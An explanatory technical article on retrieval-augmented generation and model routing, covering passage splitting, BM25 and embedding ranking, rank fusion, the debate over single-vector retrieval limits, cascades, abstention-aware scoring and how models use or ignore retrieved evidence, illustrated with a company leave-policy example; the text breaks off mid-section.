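# Retrieval-augmented generation and model routing: how they work, how they fail and how their reliability is measured

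## What retrieval and routing add to a language model

A large language model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next piece. Its predictions depend on billions of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the predictions fit a very large body of text. Products built on these models often include other components. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software fetches text relevant to a question and adds it to the model's input before the model answers. In routing, software chooses which of several models will answer, so that easy questions don't have to go to an expensive one.

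RAG makes up for what the weights lack. Routing is mostly about money, though it can move accuracy in either direction.

### What a model holds in its weights

Parametric memory is what a model can state from its weights (also called parameters) alone, without reading a document. This memory now covers common facts so well that, according to *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026), ordinary question sets no longer distinguish well between the strongest models. It fails on rare facts, private documents and events after training.

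When a language model gets a rare fact wrong, it has often stored the fact but failed to recall it. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To test storage, they gave the model the article's text up to the point where the fact appears and checked whether it could supply the fact. To test recall, they asked four questions without that context, two in each direction (such as where a band first played, and which band first played at that club), and counted the fact as recalled only if the model answered each question correctly most of the time. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95–98% of the facts, but failed to recall roughly a quarter to a third when they answered without reasoning first.

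Obscure facts suffered most. Of the facts that Gemini 3 Pro had stored, it recalled 84.6% of those from the most-viewed fifth of Wikipedia pages and 63.3% of those from the least-viewed fifth. Letting it reason before answering cut that gap from about 21 points to 12.5, at extra cost. (The recall test is strict, since one failed question out of four sinks a fact. On the other hand, a fact that made it into Wikipedia is not all that rare.)

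Private documents are a simpler case. If a company's leave policy was not in the training data, the model cannot recover it by reasoning.

Training also stops at some date, so a model lacks information about later events. The stated cutoffs of Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Grok 4.7 extend to June 2026, according to *Puzzling-Bench* (2026). In *Retrieved but Not Read* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, without search, correctly answered 24 of 103 questions about facts that had changed since February 2026. This score is a rough measure of how much a model can infer from older information. Models can also give outdated answers about changes that happened before their cutoff. Vietnam redrew its administrative map in 2025, and in the tests of *ViAdminShift* (2026), 12 of 16 models gave only the old answer 89–100% of the time for one class of absorbed units when the prompt contained no date.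 Even models that had also learned the new map tended to give the old one unless the question named the reform, which may be because there is so much older text about the old map.

### One question through a RAG system

Suppose a company's staff ask an assistant 1,000 questions about topics such as leave, expenses and equipment. The company's policy documents contain the answers to 900 of them and nothing on the other 100. The assistant can use two models, one cheap and one strong.

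An employee asks how many days of annual leave full-time staff get. The company has already split its documents into passages, which the system stores and fetches as units. The retriever ranks the passages by relevance to the question and picks the top few. The system puts these passages and the question in the input of the answering model, which writes "25 days". The model has sufficient context when the passages together contain what the answer needs. Otherwise, it should abstain, either by declining to answer or by reporting that it did not find the answer.

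Real policy collections are messier than this. Sun, Rahmfeld and colleagues (2026), in *EnterpriseRAG-Bench*, imitated one by generating about 500,000 synthetic company documents, complete with misfiled items, near-duplicates and contradictions. Some of their 500 questions have no answer anywhere in the collection. (Most of the team works at Onyx, a vendor with an interest in the subject.)

Lewis, Perez and colleagues introduced the name RAG in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2020). They split Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words and trained a retriever together with a language model of 400 million weights, which is tiny by current standards. In one experiment, they listed 82 world leaders' posts that had changed hands between December 2016 and December 2018, and asked the system who held each one, using Wikipedia as it stood at each date. With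 the edition that matched the year in question, the system was right on 70% of the 2016 leaders and 68% of the 2018 leaders. With the wrong edition, it was right on 12% and 4%. Replacing the documents updated the answers without any retraining, which still makes the method appealing, but it also meant that outdated documents led to wrong answers.

That design searches once and then answers. In *SoK*, a survey of newer systems, Mishra, Niroula and colleagues (2026) point out that the model in such a pipeline cannot request missing information, so bad search results feed directly into the answer. In the newer systems, the model writes its own search queries and can search again. In *The FACTS Leaderboard*, Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) gave 15 models a search tool and some hard questions. The models averaged between three and five searches per question.

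### One question through a router

A router picks the model before any model has answered. It might be a small classifier that estimates a question's difficulty from its wording. The question about annual leave is a one-line lookup, so it goes to the cheap model. Another employee, who dropped from five days a week to three in July and carried over four days of leave from last year, asks how much leave is left. Answering that takes several rules and some arithmetic, so the router should send it to the strong model.

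In a cascade, the cheap model answers first, a check scores its answer, and the system calls the strong model only if the check rejects that answer. *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (Moslem and Kelleher, 2026) makes the same distinction between routing and cascading, and adds that working products often combine them. A cascade has more information than a router because it can inspect an actual answer, but it runs two models on every question it escalates. In a fallback, the system hands a request to another model because a safety check, a usage limit or a fault stopped the original one.

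Cascades for paid language models go back to *FrugalGPT* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), which borrowed the idea from older work in fields such as face detection. In March 2023, the same amount of input text cost 150 times as much on GPT-4 as on GPT-J, a small open model. In the paper's main example, models had to tell from news headlines about gold which way the price was moving. GPT-J answered first, and a small scoring model rated its answer between 0 and 1. The system kept the answer if it scored above 0.96. Otherwise, a second cheap model, J1-Large, answered, with a threshold of 0.37, and the remaining headlines went to GPT-4. The cascade cost 80% less than GPT-4 alone and was 1.5% more accurate. It could be more accurate because, on about 6% of the headlines, GPT-4 was wrong and a cheaper model was right.

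*FrugalGPT* is better known for a saving of "up to 98%". In Chen and colleagues' table, that figure applies only to the gold headlines, at the spending level that just matches GPT-4's accuracy. The equivalent savings are 73% for a legal dataset and 59% for reading comprehension. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026) instead presents the 98% as a result for the full set of tests. Chen and colleagues also warn that the cascade needs labelled training examples similar to the questions it will be given in use.

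### Correct and grounded

An answer is correct if it is true, and grounded if the retrieved passages support it. A RAG system can produce an answer that is one but not the other, as the question about annual leave shows. Suppose the true figure is 25 days.

| | Grounded | Ungrounded |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct** | A passage from the current policy gives 25 days. The assistant answers 25. | The passages cover only sick leave, and no policy document gives the figure. The assistant answers 25 from parametric memory or by a lucky guess. |
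| **Incorrect** | A passage from a superseded handbook gives 22 days. The assistant answers 22. | The passages cover only sick leave. The assistant answers 30. |

A system with retrieval can sometimes answer correctly even when the answer is not in the documents it retrieves. Lewis and colleagues found that on one set of real search questions, their system was right 11.8% of the time when no retrieved passage contained the answer. A system that could only copy text from the passages would have scored zero on those questions. The company may not want such answers, though, because an employee can't check them against the policy.

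In its broad use, "hallucination" means a confident statement that is false or ungrounded. Using one word for both kinds of failure causes a good deal of confusion. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) follows earlier work in separating factuality errors, which conflict with the world, from faithfulness errors, which involve the supplied text or instructions. The lucky 25 is true but ungrounded, so whether it counts as a hallucination depends on whether the test is truth or grounding.

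A model that is better than another at recalling facts may be worse at keeping its answers grounded in a supplied document. In tests by Cheng and colleagues, OpenAI's o3 scored 57.1% on questions answered from parametric memory and 36.2% on keeping long answers grounded in a supplied document. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 30.7% on the first task and 69.9% on the second. Both models are old now, but their results suggest that a buyer can't judge a model's factuality from a single score.

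### Right, wrong and declined

An assistant can answer a question correctly, answer it wrongly, or decline to answer. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA*, which presented a test of short factual questions, graded models this way, and later benchmarks have done the same. Accuracy is the share of all questions answered correctly, so it does not distinguish wrong answers from declined questions.

Suppose one version of the company's assistant gets 800 of the 1,000 questions right and 200 wrong. Another gets 800 right and 50 wrong, and declines 150. Both have an accuracy of 80%. Most employers would much prefer the second version, because people act on a wrong answer about notice periods, whereas those told "not found" ask the personnel office. But the second version also declined at least 50 questions it could have answered, since the documents lack an answer to only 100.

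Real models show the same effect at full size. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* compares two of the company's small models on SimpleQA:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

The o4-mini model ranks higher on accuracy, but it also gave nearly three times as many wrong answers. Cheng and colleagues found a similar reversal with different questions. In their test, o4-mini was right on 20.4% and GPT-5 mini on 16.0%, but subtraction gives error rates of about 69% for o4-mini and about 16% for GPT-5 mini.

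Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that such rankings help to cause the problem. If a blank and a wrong answer both score zero, guessing can only raise a model's score, so developers who tune their models to these rankings will get models that guess. Graders can instead deduct marks for wrong answers. How readily a model declines to answer seems to depend a lot on how its developers finished training it. In *LLMLagBench* (2025), models declined between 13% (the small Gemma 3-4B) and 99% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) of questions about events after their training data ended.

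A system is honest if it claims no more than it has grounds for and accurately reports its sources, its failed searches and which model answered. Honesty is separate from correctness. An assistant that wrongly answers "22 days, according to the 2023 handbook" is still honest if that handbook is what it found. An assistant that gives the correct figure of 25 from memory but cites the sick-leave policy is dishonest. It is also dishonest for a system to credit the strong model with an answer that came from the cheaper one, even if the answer is good.

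### Errors that arrive with each part

Each part that the company adds to its assistant removes some errors and introduces others. Retrieval supplies the leave policy, which neither model had in its weights, but it may fetch last year's edition. A router saves money but will sometimes send a hard question to the cheap model. The check in a cascade catches some of the cheap model's mistakes and misses others, and it may also reject a correct answer and pass the question to the strong model, which then gets it wrong. The test score of the best model is therefore a poor guide to the reliability of the whole system.

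Questions can go unanswered even when retrieval is perfect. *ENTLORE* (2026) poses 907 questions about 2,341 workplace documents. With exactly the right documents in the input, 12.6% of the plain lookups and 6.2% of the questions that combine sources still went unanswered. The figure rose to 30.4% for questions that depend on relations between people, teams and projects that the records leave implicit. Company staff often ask such questions, for example who has to approve something now that a team has moved.

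Retrieval and routing also affect each other. *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022) found that a single retrieved paragraph significantly improved the accuracy of smaller models. If that carries over to the company's cheap model, adding the policy documents will let it handle more questions, and a router tuned before the documents were added will send too many of the 1,000 questions to the strong model.

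## Preparing documents and finding the right passages

Before the company's assistant can answer questions, software has to split the policy documents into passages and build an index, a data structure that makes the passages quick to search.

### Splitting documents into passages

The simplest method cuts the text after a fixed number of words or characters. It works on any document but sometimes cuts a rule in half, so developers usually let neighbouring passages overlap. *Graph Topology Meets Energy-Driven Pathfinding* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) used passages of 1,200 characters with an overlap of 150. Developers can also cut policy documents at headings and paragraph breaks, which keeps most rules whole. A third option is to train a model to find where the topic changes.

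A short passage matches a narrow question well but may leave out conditions that qualify what it says. A longer passage is more likely to include those conditions, but it is harder to match because it mixes topics. *Taxonomy of the Retrieval System Framework* (2026) points out that an embedding, explained below, has the same size however long the text is. Some systems search over short passages and then give the model the whole section around each match.

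Li and colleagues measured how much it helps to divide text at natural breaks. Their system, ThreadRAG, fetches text and then divides it again into pieces of a sentence or two, using a small model trained on 100 Wikipedia documents that larger models had divided. When they switched to fixed-length pieces, the share of exact answers fell from 42.2% to 38.8% on HotpotQA, a set of questions that each need facts from several Wikipedia articles. Two other question sets showed similar losses. The effect is modest, and because ThreadRAG makes this division after the search, it mostly reflects how well the system could use the text, not how easily it could find it.

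Separating a passage from its heading causes a worse problem for the company. Suppose a section headed "Staff on fixed-term contracts" includes the sentence "Annual leave is 20 days", and the split leaves the heading in the previous passage. A permanent employee who asks about annual leave may be told 20 days, which matches the passage but is wrong for permanent staff. If a fixed-term employee asks and mentions their contract, the system may not retrieve the passage, because it no longer contains the words "fixed-term". The failure is hard to spot from the answer because the quoted sentence is genuine, and it becomes obvious only when someone opens the document. The usual remedy, which takes little work, is to add the document title and headings to the start of every passage before indexing it.

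### Ranking by keywords

BM25, which Stephen Robertson and colleagues developed in the 1990s, is still the standard formula for ranking by keywords. The score of a passage $d$ for a question $q$ is a sum over the words $t$ in the question:

$$\text{score}(q,d)=\sum_{t\in q}\ln\left(1+\frac{N-n_t+0.5}{n_t+0.5}\right)\times\frac{f\,(k_1+1)}{f+k_1\left(1-b+b\,\frac{|d|}{L}\right)}$$

The logarithm gives rare words more weight. $N$ is the number of passages, and $n_t$ is the number that contain the word. If 400 of the company's 5,000 passages contain "leave" and 4 contain "sabbatical", the weights are about 2.5 for "leave" and 7.0 for "sabbatical".

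The fraction on the right adjusts for repetition and length. The word occurs $f$ times in the passage, and $k_1$, usually between 1.2 and 2, controls how quickly the effect of extra occurrences levels off. With $k_1$ at 1.2 and a passage of average length, one occurrence multiplies the weight by 1, three by 1.57 and ten by 1.96, and the multiplier always stays below 2.2. A long passage is more likely to contain any given word by chance, so the formula compares the passage's length $|d|$ with the average length $L$. The constant $b$, often 0.75, sets the size of this correction. With these values of $k_1$ and $b$, one occurrence in a passage of twice the average length multiplies the weight by 0.71.

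For the search "sabbatical leave", an average-length passage that contains each word once scores about 9.5. One that repeats "leave" ten times but doesn't contain "sabbatical" scores about 5.0.

BM25 needs no training and is good at matching exact strings such as form numbers and surnames. It does poorly when the query and the document use different words, a problem called vocabulary mismatch. For example, "Can I take time off when my baby is born?" has almost no words in common with a policy on parental leave. A sign of this problem is that a search fails until someone rewords the question in the document's terms. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval* on 46 short documents by replacing words with synonyms, such as "spectacles" for "glasses". BM25's score dropped by more than 89%, while Qwen3 Embedding's, which doesn't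 depend on shared words, dropped by 38.9%.

### Ranking by meaning

An embedding is a list of numbers, or vector, that represents a text. Embedding models learn from questions paired with relevant passages, and training adjusts the model until the vectors of a pair point in similar directions. The system embeds all its passages in advance. When a question comes in, it only has to embed the question and look for the passage vectors with the highest cosine similarity:

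$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}$$

The top of the fraction is the sum of the products of matching entries. The bottom is the product of the two vectors' lengths, so only their directions affect the similarity. For the vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3), the similarity is 24/25, or 0.96. Two vectors at right angles have a similarity of 0.

A good embedding model will place the question about the baby near the parental leave policy. It is less dependable with form numbers, because two codes that differ by one digit may get nearly the same vector.

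The company can compare each question with all 5,000 of its passages, so it has no reason to trade accuracy for speed. Lewis and colleagues' original RAG system had 21 million Wikipedia passages. With 768 numbers per vector, comparing a question with all of them would take about 16 billion multiplications. Large systems therefore use approximate nearest-neighbour search. One method groups the vectors into clusters and searches only those nearest the question. Another links each vector to some of its neighbours and follows the links towards the question. Developers can also store the numbers at lower precision to save memory. All of these methods will occasionally miss the closest passage, and their settings trade accuracy against speed.

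BM25 and cosine similarity don't account for whether a passage is outdated or duplicated. The superseded handbook gives 22 days of annual leave and the current one 25, in otherwise identical sentences, so the two passages get almost the same score and either might come first. Duplicates also take up places, so if the system passes on five passages and three are copies of one page, there is room for only two others. The signs of these problems are near-identical text in the results and answers that switch between 22 and 25 when someone rewords the question. Better ranking doesn't help much. The company should store a date and status with every passage, keep superseded versions out of ordinary searches, and drop duplicates before picking the top five.

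### Merging ranked lists and reranking

Since keyword and embedding search fail on different questions, many systems run both and merge the results. Adding the scores directly doesn't work well, because BM25 has no upper limit and cosine similarity can't exceed 1. A developer can rescale the scores and take a weighted average, as in Li and colleagues' search, which gives the two methods equal weight. Reciprocal rank fusion avoids the issue by ignoring the scores and using only the ranks:

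$$\text{fused score}(p)=\sum_{\text{lists}}\frac{1}{60+\text{rank of }p}$$

A passage ranked 1st in one list and 20th in the other scores 1/61 + 1/80 = 0.0289. A passage ranked 5th in one and 6th in the other scores 1/65 + 1/66 = 0.0305, so it ranks higher. Adding the constant 60 to each rank makes agreement between the lists count for this much. Without it, the first passage would rank higher, with a score of 1.05 against 0.37.

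Reciprocal rank fusion can rank the right passage too low when it uses different words from the query. If embedding search ranks that passage 1st and keyword search doesn't return it, its fused score is 1/61, or 0.0164. A passage ranked 60th in both lists scores higher, at 0.0167. Combining rescaled scores instead would preserve the right passage's large lead in embedding search, but the scales would have to be tuned.

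Next, a reranker can reorder the merged list. The embedding model processes each passage before anyone has asked a question, whereas a reranker processes the question and a passage together, so it can distinguish a passage that applies to part-time staff from one that only mentions them. It has to run once for every question-passage pair, which is too slow for a whole collection but fast enough for the top 50 or 100 passages. It can't recover a passage that the first search missed.

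Multi-vector models store a vector for every word or word fragment, find the best match in the passage for each piece of the question, and add up the similarities. This keeps more detail than a single vector but makes the index much larger.

The usual measure of retrieval is recall@k, the share of the relevant passages that appear in the top k results. For the employee who dropped from five days a week to three in July, the answer depends on four passages: the full-time entitlement, the part-time formula, the rule for changes during the year and the limit on carrying leave over. If three of them are in the top five, recall@5 is 3/4, or 75%, but the model still lacks sufficient context because the answer needs all four. Some evaluators count a search as successful if it finds at least one relevant passage, so they would give this one a full score. Increasing k never lowers recall, but a longer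 list takes more computation to process, and irrelevant passages can mislead the answering model.

### How much a single vector can hold

Researchers disagree about how well embeddings handle questions that need several documents. Weller and colleagues argue that search that uses one vector per text can't return every combination of documents users might want, however good the training is.

Their proof starts with n documents, each represented by a vector of length 1 with d entries. Suppose that for every set of k documents, there should be some question vector that scores all k above all the others by a gap of at least 2γ. Take two different sets, and pick one document that is only in the first and one that is only in the second. The first question vector has to prefer the first document by 2γ, and the second has to prefer the other by 2γ. Some short algebra shows that the two question vectors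 must then be at least 2γ apart. So every possible set needs its own question vector, with some clear space around it. The number of vectors that fit depends on d, which gives

$$d\ \ge\ \frac{\ln\binom{n}{k}}{\ln(1+1/\gamma)}$$

where $\binom{n}{k}$ is the number of possible sets. For a million documents and a gap of 0.2, vectors need at least 12 entries to return every pair, 52 for every set of 10, 425 for every set of 100 and 3,296 for every set of 1,000. The largest embeddings in research have about 4,096 entries. For a system that fetches ten passages, then, this bound is not much of a threat.

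Weller and colleagues expected real limits to be far tighter. In an experiment without any text, they let an optimiser choose the vectors freely, solely to make every pair of documents retrievable, and added documents until it no longer could. Extrapolating from small cases, they estimated that vectors with 768 entries would fail at about 1.7 million documents, and those with 4,096 entries at about 250 million.

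A test called LIMIT has 50,000 short documents listing what invented people like, and 1,000 questions of the form "who likes X?", each with exactly two correct documents. The correct documents all come from a group of 46, chosen because 46 documents form 1,035 pairs, just enough for the questions. Embedding models struggled to find even 20% of the correct documents in their top 100 results. With the other 49,954 documents removed, the best embedding model found less than 60% of the correct documents in its top two. BM25 came close to a perfect score on the full set. Gemini 2.5 Pro, given the 46 documents and all 1,000 questions at once, answered every question correctly.

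*Taxonomy of the Retrieval System Framework* took these results as evidence of "a fundamental representational ceiling". Several replies disagree about the cause. S, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *On Strengths and Limitations of Single-Vector Embeddings*, point to an older theorem showing that vectors with 2k+1 entries are enough to retrieve any k documents, so retrieving any pair requires only five entries. Wang, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *$\mathbb{R}^{2k}$ is Theoretically Large Enough for Embedding-based Top-k Retrieval*, also prove that the minimum number of entries depends on k, not on the size of the collection.

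Four numbers per document are enough to retrieve any chosen pair from a billion documents. If the documents are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and document t has the vector (t, t², t³, t⁴), then the question vector (420, −142, 20, −1) retrieves documents 3 and 7. It gives document t a score of 441 − (t−3)²(t−7)², so documents 3 and 7 score 441 and every other document scores less (document 5 scores 425). A question vector for any other pair can be built the same way.

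In a large collection, however, the gaps are minute compared with the lengths of the vectors, so a little rounding would scramble the ranking, which is why Weller and colleagues required a gap. *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?* (Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues, 2026) shows that even the widest possible gap needs a number of vector entries that grows only with k times the logarithm of the collection's size. For a fixed k, going from a million documents to a trillion roughly doubles that number. The paper also shows that the optimiser in this kind of experiment succeeds with much shorter vectors under a different training objective. The breaking points of 1.7 million and 250 million therefore probably reflect the optimiser as much as the geometry.

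Wang and colleagues also derive an upper limit on the gap. For large collections, it is about 1/√k at any vector length, where k is the number of documents in a set, so a gap of 0.2 is impossible for sets of more than about 25 documents. The figures of 425 and 3,296 entries above therefore apply to a requirement that no embedding could meet, which makes them a poor argument for or against longer vectors.

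Results on LIMIT itself also count against vector length as the explanation. Weller and colleagues found that freely chosen vectors with 12 entries could handle the 46 documents, while the embedding models, whose vectors had 1,024 to 4,096 entries, could not. They acknowledge that this suggests the models have other weaknesses, though they also found that scores rose with vector length.

The most direct evidence about the cause comes from Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard*. They kept the document vectors fixed and calculated, for each question, a vector that would retrieve the right documents as well as possible. These vectors reached a recall of at least 95% on nearly all of 20 datasets, while the vectors that embedding models produced for the questions rarely got above 50%. Because the calculation used the correct answers, the 95% shows only that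 such vectors exist, but it does mean that the document vectors were seldom the obstacle.

Extra training didn't close the gap. On BRIGHT, a benchmark of hard questions that share few words with their answers, a trained Qwen3 model reached 98.2% recall on the questions it had trained on and 24.5% on new ones. On LIMIT, the same model had perfect recall on its training questions and 6.8% on new ones, while a multi-vector model reached 99.8% on new ones. Wikum and colleagues caution that other training methods might do better. They also prove that some retrieval tasks are hard to learn for any method that uses only averages over the training data, even when a small network could solve them perfectly. They describe the task in the proof as contrived, and a method that looks at individual examples can learn it quickly.

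Vector length can still matter. *Retrieval Needs Multivectors* (2026) proves that for one family of tasks, the length of single vectors must grow exponentially with the size of the task, and that using several vectors per text can avoid this growth. The 2k+1 theorem implies that such tasks have an enormous number of relevant documents per question, which is rare for questions about company policy.

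Weller and colleagues seem to be right that single-vector search can fail on very simple questions, but mostly wrong about why. The practical advice for the company is much the same whatever the reason. VentureBeat reports that one warning sign is a system that keeps returning one of the relevant documents when the question needs several. The recommended response is to combine embeddings with other search methods.

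### Rewriting the question and searching again

Sometimes a search fails because of how the question is worded. An employee who has just read about annual leave might ask "and for part-timers?", which is useless as a search on its own. A model can rewrite it as "annual leave entitlement for part-time staff". It can also replace everyday words with the terms used in the documents, or break a complicated question into simpler ones.

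The rewriting model may add something wrong. Li and colleagues have a model extract search terms from each question. Their prompt includes an example question about the college sport of "the person who founded Google", with the search terms "Google" and "Larry Page". The second term comes from parametric memory and leaves out the other founder, Sergey Brin. Searching with the original question as well, as ThreadRAG does, limits the effect of such errors.

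Splitting a question up in advance only works if all the parts are known at the start. Suppose an employee asks who can approve a £3,000 expense for their team. The system has to find out which department the team belongs to before it can search for that department's approval rules. In the newer systems that Mishra and colleagues survey, the model decides after each step whether to search, reason, use another tool or stop, up to a maximum number of steps. It can also decide not to search at all. ThreadRAG uses a simpler loop. A model checks whether the text found so far is enough to answer the question. If not, it identifies what is missing and the system searches for that, for at most three rounds.

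Each search takes time and costs money, and mistakes can carry forward. In Mishra and colleagues' formal description, the system adds every result and every intermediate conclusion to a working memory, which guides the next choice. If the first search turns up last year's organisation chart, the assistant will look up the wrong department's approval rules. It may well find them, and they may be current, so the last search looks like a success. A check for sufficient context may also pass, because the chain of evidence has no visible gap. To find the error, someone has to go back through the queries in order, so the system should log every query as well as the final passages.

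### Counting retrieval failures

Li and colleagues also looked at where their system goes wrong. They took a random sample of 200 wrong answers to HotpotQA questions and sorted them by hand:

| Cause | Errors | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The first search missed the evidence | 149 | 74.5% |
| The model had the evidence but answered wrongly | 42 | 21.0% |
| The system found the evidence but filtered it out | 9 | 4.5% |

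These results don't show that three-quarters of RAG errors in general come from retrieval. The percentages are also shares of the sampled errors, not of all questions. With GPT-4o mini as the answering model, ThreadRAG got 57.6% of the HotpotQA questions exactly right. If the sample came from that run, the first search failed on about 32% of all questions and the model misread good evidence on about 9%.

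The shares also depend on the set-up. The search returned only five passages, every question needed several pieces of evidence, and the collection included passages chosen to distract. On simple policy lookups, the same retriever would probably miss much less, so the model's share of the errors would rise even if the model got no worse. A weaker answering model would also account for a larger share. Li and colleagues found that accuracy peaked at five passages, so returning more may not reduce the errors.

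The breakdown also depends on how errors are defined. Li and colleagues count a retrieval failure when the search finds no document with the supporting evidence, so it's unclear how they classify a question when the search finds only one of two necessary documents. Exact-match scoring may also have marked some correct answers wrong because of their wording, and the breakdown has no category for those. Finally, each error is attributed to the first step that failed. Perfect retrieval would have fixed fewer than the 149 of 200 errors attributed to retrieval, because the model would still have got some of those questions wrong with the evidence.

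## How models use the passages they are given, and how passages mislead them

An answer can be wrong even when the search has worked, as in 42 of the 200 errors that Li and colleagues sorted. In *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, An, Zhang and Dredze (2025) measured how often this happens on 445 harmless questions. They gave eleven models five Wikipedia paragraphs per question and kept only questions whose correct answer appeared in those paragraphs. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, answering 77.8% correctly and declining 3.8%, which leaves about 18% wrong. GPT-4o answered 70.8% correctly. These models date from 2024. Not every wrong answer was a misreading, because a paragraph can contain the right name without supporting the answer.

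### Position and length

The order of the passages can affect a model's accuracy. In *Lost in the Middle* (2023), Liu, Lin and colleagues gave models 10, 20 or 30 passages per question, only one of which contained the answer, and varied that passage's position in the list. Accuracy was highest when it came first or last and lower when it came in between. GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy fell by more than 20 percentage points, and at its lowest it was worse than with no passages.

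Models have improved a lot since then. Gemini 2.5 Pro got a perfect score on Weller and colleagues' 46 documents, so it almost certainly didn't overlook the ones in the middle. But those documents were short and shared their wording with the questions. It is harder to find one exception in a long leave policy when the exception is phrased differently from the question.

Adding passages makes the input longer and usually adds unhelpful text, and either could lower accuracy. The company can test these effects separately, along with the effect of passage order. To test order, it can shuffle the same five passages and see whether the answers change. A few repeat runs in the original order would show how much the answers vary through randomness in the model. Padding the input with unrelated text tests the effect of length, and replacing that padding with passages on similar topics tests whether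 they distract the model.

### Near misses and partial answers

If an employee asks about annual leave, a passage about leave at the company's Irish subsidiary might mislead them, because it has the right words and a plausible number of days. An unrelated passage, such as one about the car park, is unlikely to. Passages that mislead in this way are called distractors. Because a retriever ranks passages by similarity, it tends to return distractors when it fails to find the right passage.

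*RAG-Safety-Bench* (Indira Saravanan and Fraser, 2026) tested five open models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, on 1,000 questions from the MIRAGE benchmark. The models answered 4–10% of the questions correctly without documents, 82–92% with a set of documents that included the answer, and 20–33% with a mixture of useful documents and distractors. The distractors may not explain the whole drop, because the mixed setting also limits how much of the useful text the models receive.

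A model can also use some of the evidence and leave out the rest. Calculating leave for the employee who went from five days a week to three requires four rules. If the model overlooks the limit on carrying leave over, it will still produce a definite number of days, and a real passage may support each step of its working.

Mala, Gezici and Giannotti, in *Disentangling Faithfulness Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, give an example from their tests of models with 2 to 8 billion weights. The models were asked about the queen who launched the Danish royal yacht *Dannebrog*: which other country was she queen of between 1918 and 1944? The answer is Iceland. One response was "Denmark", which ignores the word "other". Another identified the queen and mentioned Iceland, but dated her reign there to 1832–1863. A reviewer who skims for the right names would probably pass the second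 response. It is safer to list what the question asks for and check each item separately.

### When a passage contradicts the model's memory

Suppose the current policy gives 25 days of annual leave, not counting public holidays. The legal minimum in the UK is 28 days, which does count them, and that figure appears often in a model's training data. The model may wrongly "correct" the policy to 28 instead of following the passage. But if an old handbook quotes last year's rate of statutory sick pay, and the model has the new rate in its parametric memory, following the passage produces an answer that is grounded but wrong.

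The company's assistant will usually be right more often if it follows the passage when the passage contradicts the model's memory. Suppose the two disagree on 50 of the 900 answerable questions, and the passage is right on 45, the memory on 3 and neither on 2. A model that always follows the passage gets 45 right. A model that relied on its memory for the three questions where the memory is right would get 48, but if it also overrode more than three correct passages, it would get fewer than 45. Passages on the open web are less trustworthy, so more scepticism could be justified there. In either setting, the assistant can report the disagreement instead of silently choosing one answer.

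Telling a model to use only the documents doesn't reliably keep its memory out. An and colleagues replaced the five relevant paragraphs with five random ones and kept that instruction, so a fully obedient model would have got almost nothing right. Llama-3-8B got 0.3% right and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 1.9%, but Llama-2-70B got 21.1% and Phi-3-Medium 28.8%. (The random paragraphs didn't generally contradict anything, so this measures how much memory leaks in, not which source wins a conflict.)

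Instructing a model to use only the passages can also make its answers less accurate. *Facet-Level Tracing of Evidence Uncertainty and Hallucination in RAG* (Elchafei, Swain and colleagues, 2026) tested three models with passages only, with memory only and with both. It scored answers by F1, which measures how many words an answer shares with the reference answer and reaches 1 for a perfect match. On hard HotpotQA questions, GPT-4o mini scored 0.41 with passages only, 0.43 with memory only and 0.61 with both.

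Combining passages with a model's memory doesn't always help. Without any passages, GPT-4o mini correctly answered "Serb" when asked for the national descent of an Ottoman grand vizier whose title indicated that he had been castrated. When it had passages and could still use its memory, it changed its answer to "Bosnian".

The company may still prefer the strict instruction, because an employee has no passage to check when an answer comes from the model's training, but it should expect more questions to go unanswered.

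### Tracing how evidence reaches an answer

Elchafei and colleagues also studied where RAG answers go wrong. They split 3,000 HotpotQA questions and 1,500 medical questions into about 35,000 smaller ones, called facets, and retrieved five passages for each. When a model failed on a facet using only the passages but succeeded when it could also use its memory, they classed the evidence as "overridden". They take this to mean that the system found relevant evidence and the model ignored it. Overrides made up 28.4% of the medical facets and 42.3% of the HotpotQA facets, compared with 7.0% and 5.8% for retrieval failures. They conclude that the main problem is getting models to use evidence rather than finding it.

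That conclusion doesn't follow from the test. A model restricted to the passages should decline when they don't contain the answer. If it answers from memory once the restriction is removed, it hasn't overridden the passages, because they gave no answer.

The paper's worked example looks like a case of this. The question is which Oklahoma player in the 1951 Sugar Bowl went on to win the Heisman Trophy. The retrieved passages had high similarity scores, but an automatic check scored their support for the two parts of the answer at only 0.00 and 0.10 out of 1. The model declined to answer from the passages alone, but correctly named Billy Vessels when it could also use its memory. Elchafei and colleagues labelled both parts "overridden", although their notes on the second describe the evidence as insufficient.

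The retrieval failure rates are also odd. All three models used the same retriever and the same facets, yet the rate on the medical facets was 20.6% for Gemini 2.0 Flash, 0.2% for GPT-4o mini and 0.1% for Llama-3-8B, so this category must measure something besides retrieval. The HotpotQA facets may also make memory look better than it is, because Elchafei and colleagues wrote them from the sentences that contain the evidence. One facet was "Did Billy Vessels win the Heisman Trophy?", which gives away the answer to the original question.

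In *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails*, Guo, Lin and colleagues (2026) examined what happens inside a model, mostly Llama-3 8B, which processes text through 32 layers. For each answer, they built an attribution graph, in which each point represents a piece of text and each link estimates how much one piece influenced another on the way to the answer. To make these influences add up, they replaced part of the model with a simpler approximation and held fixed the model's attention weights, which control how much each piece of text draws on the others.

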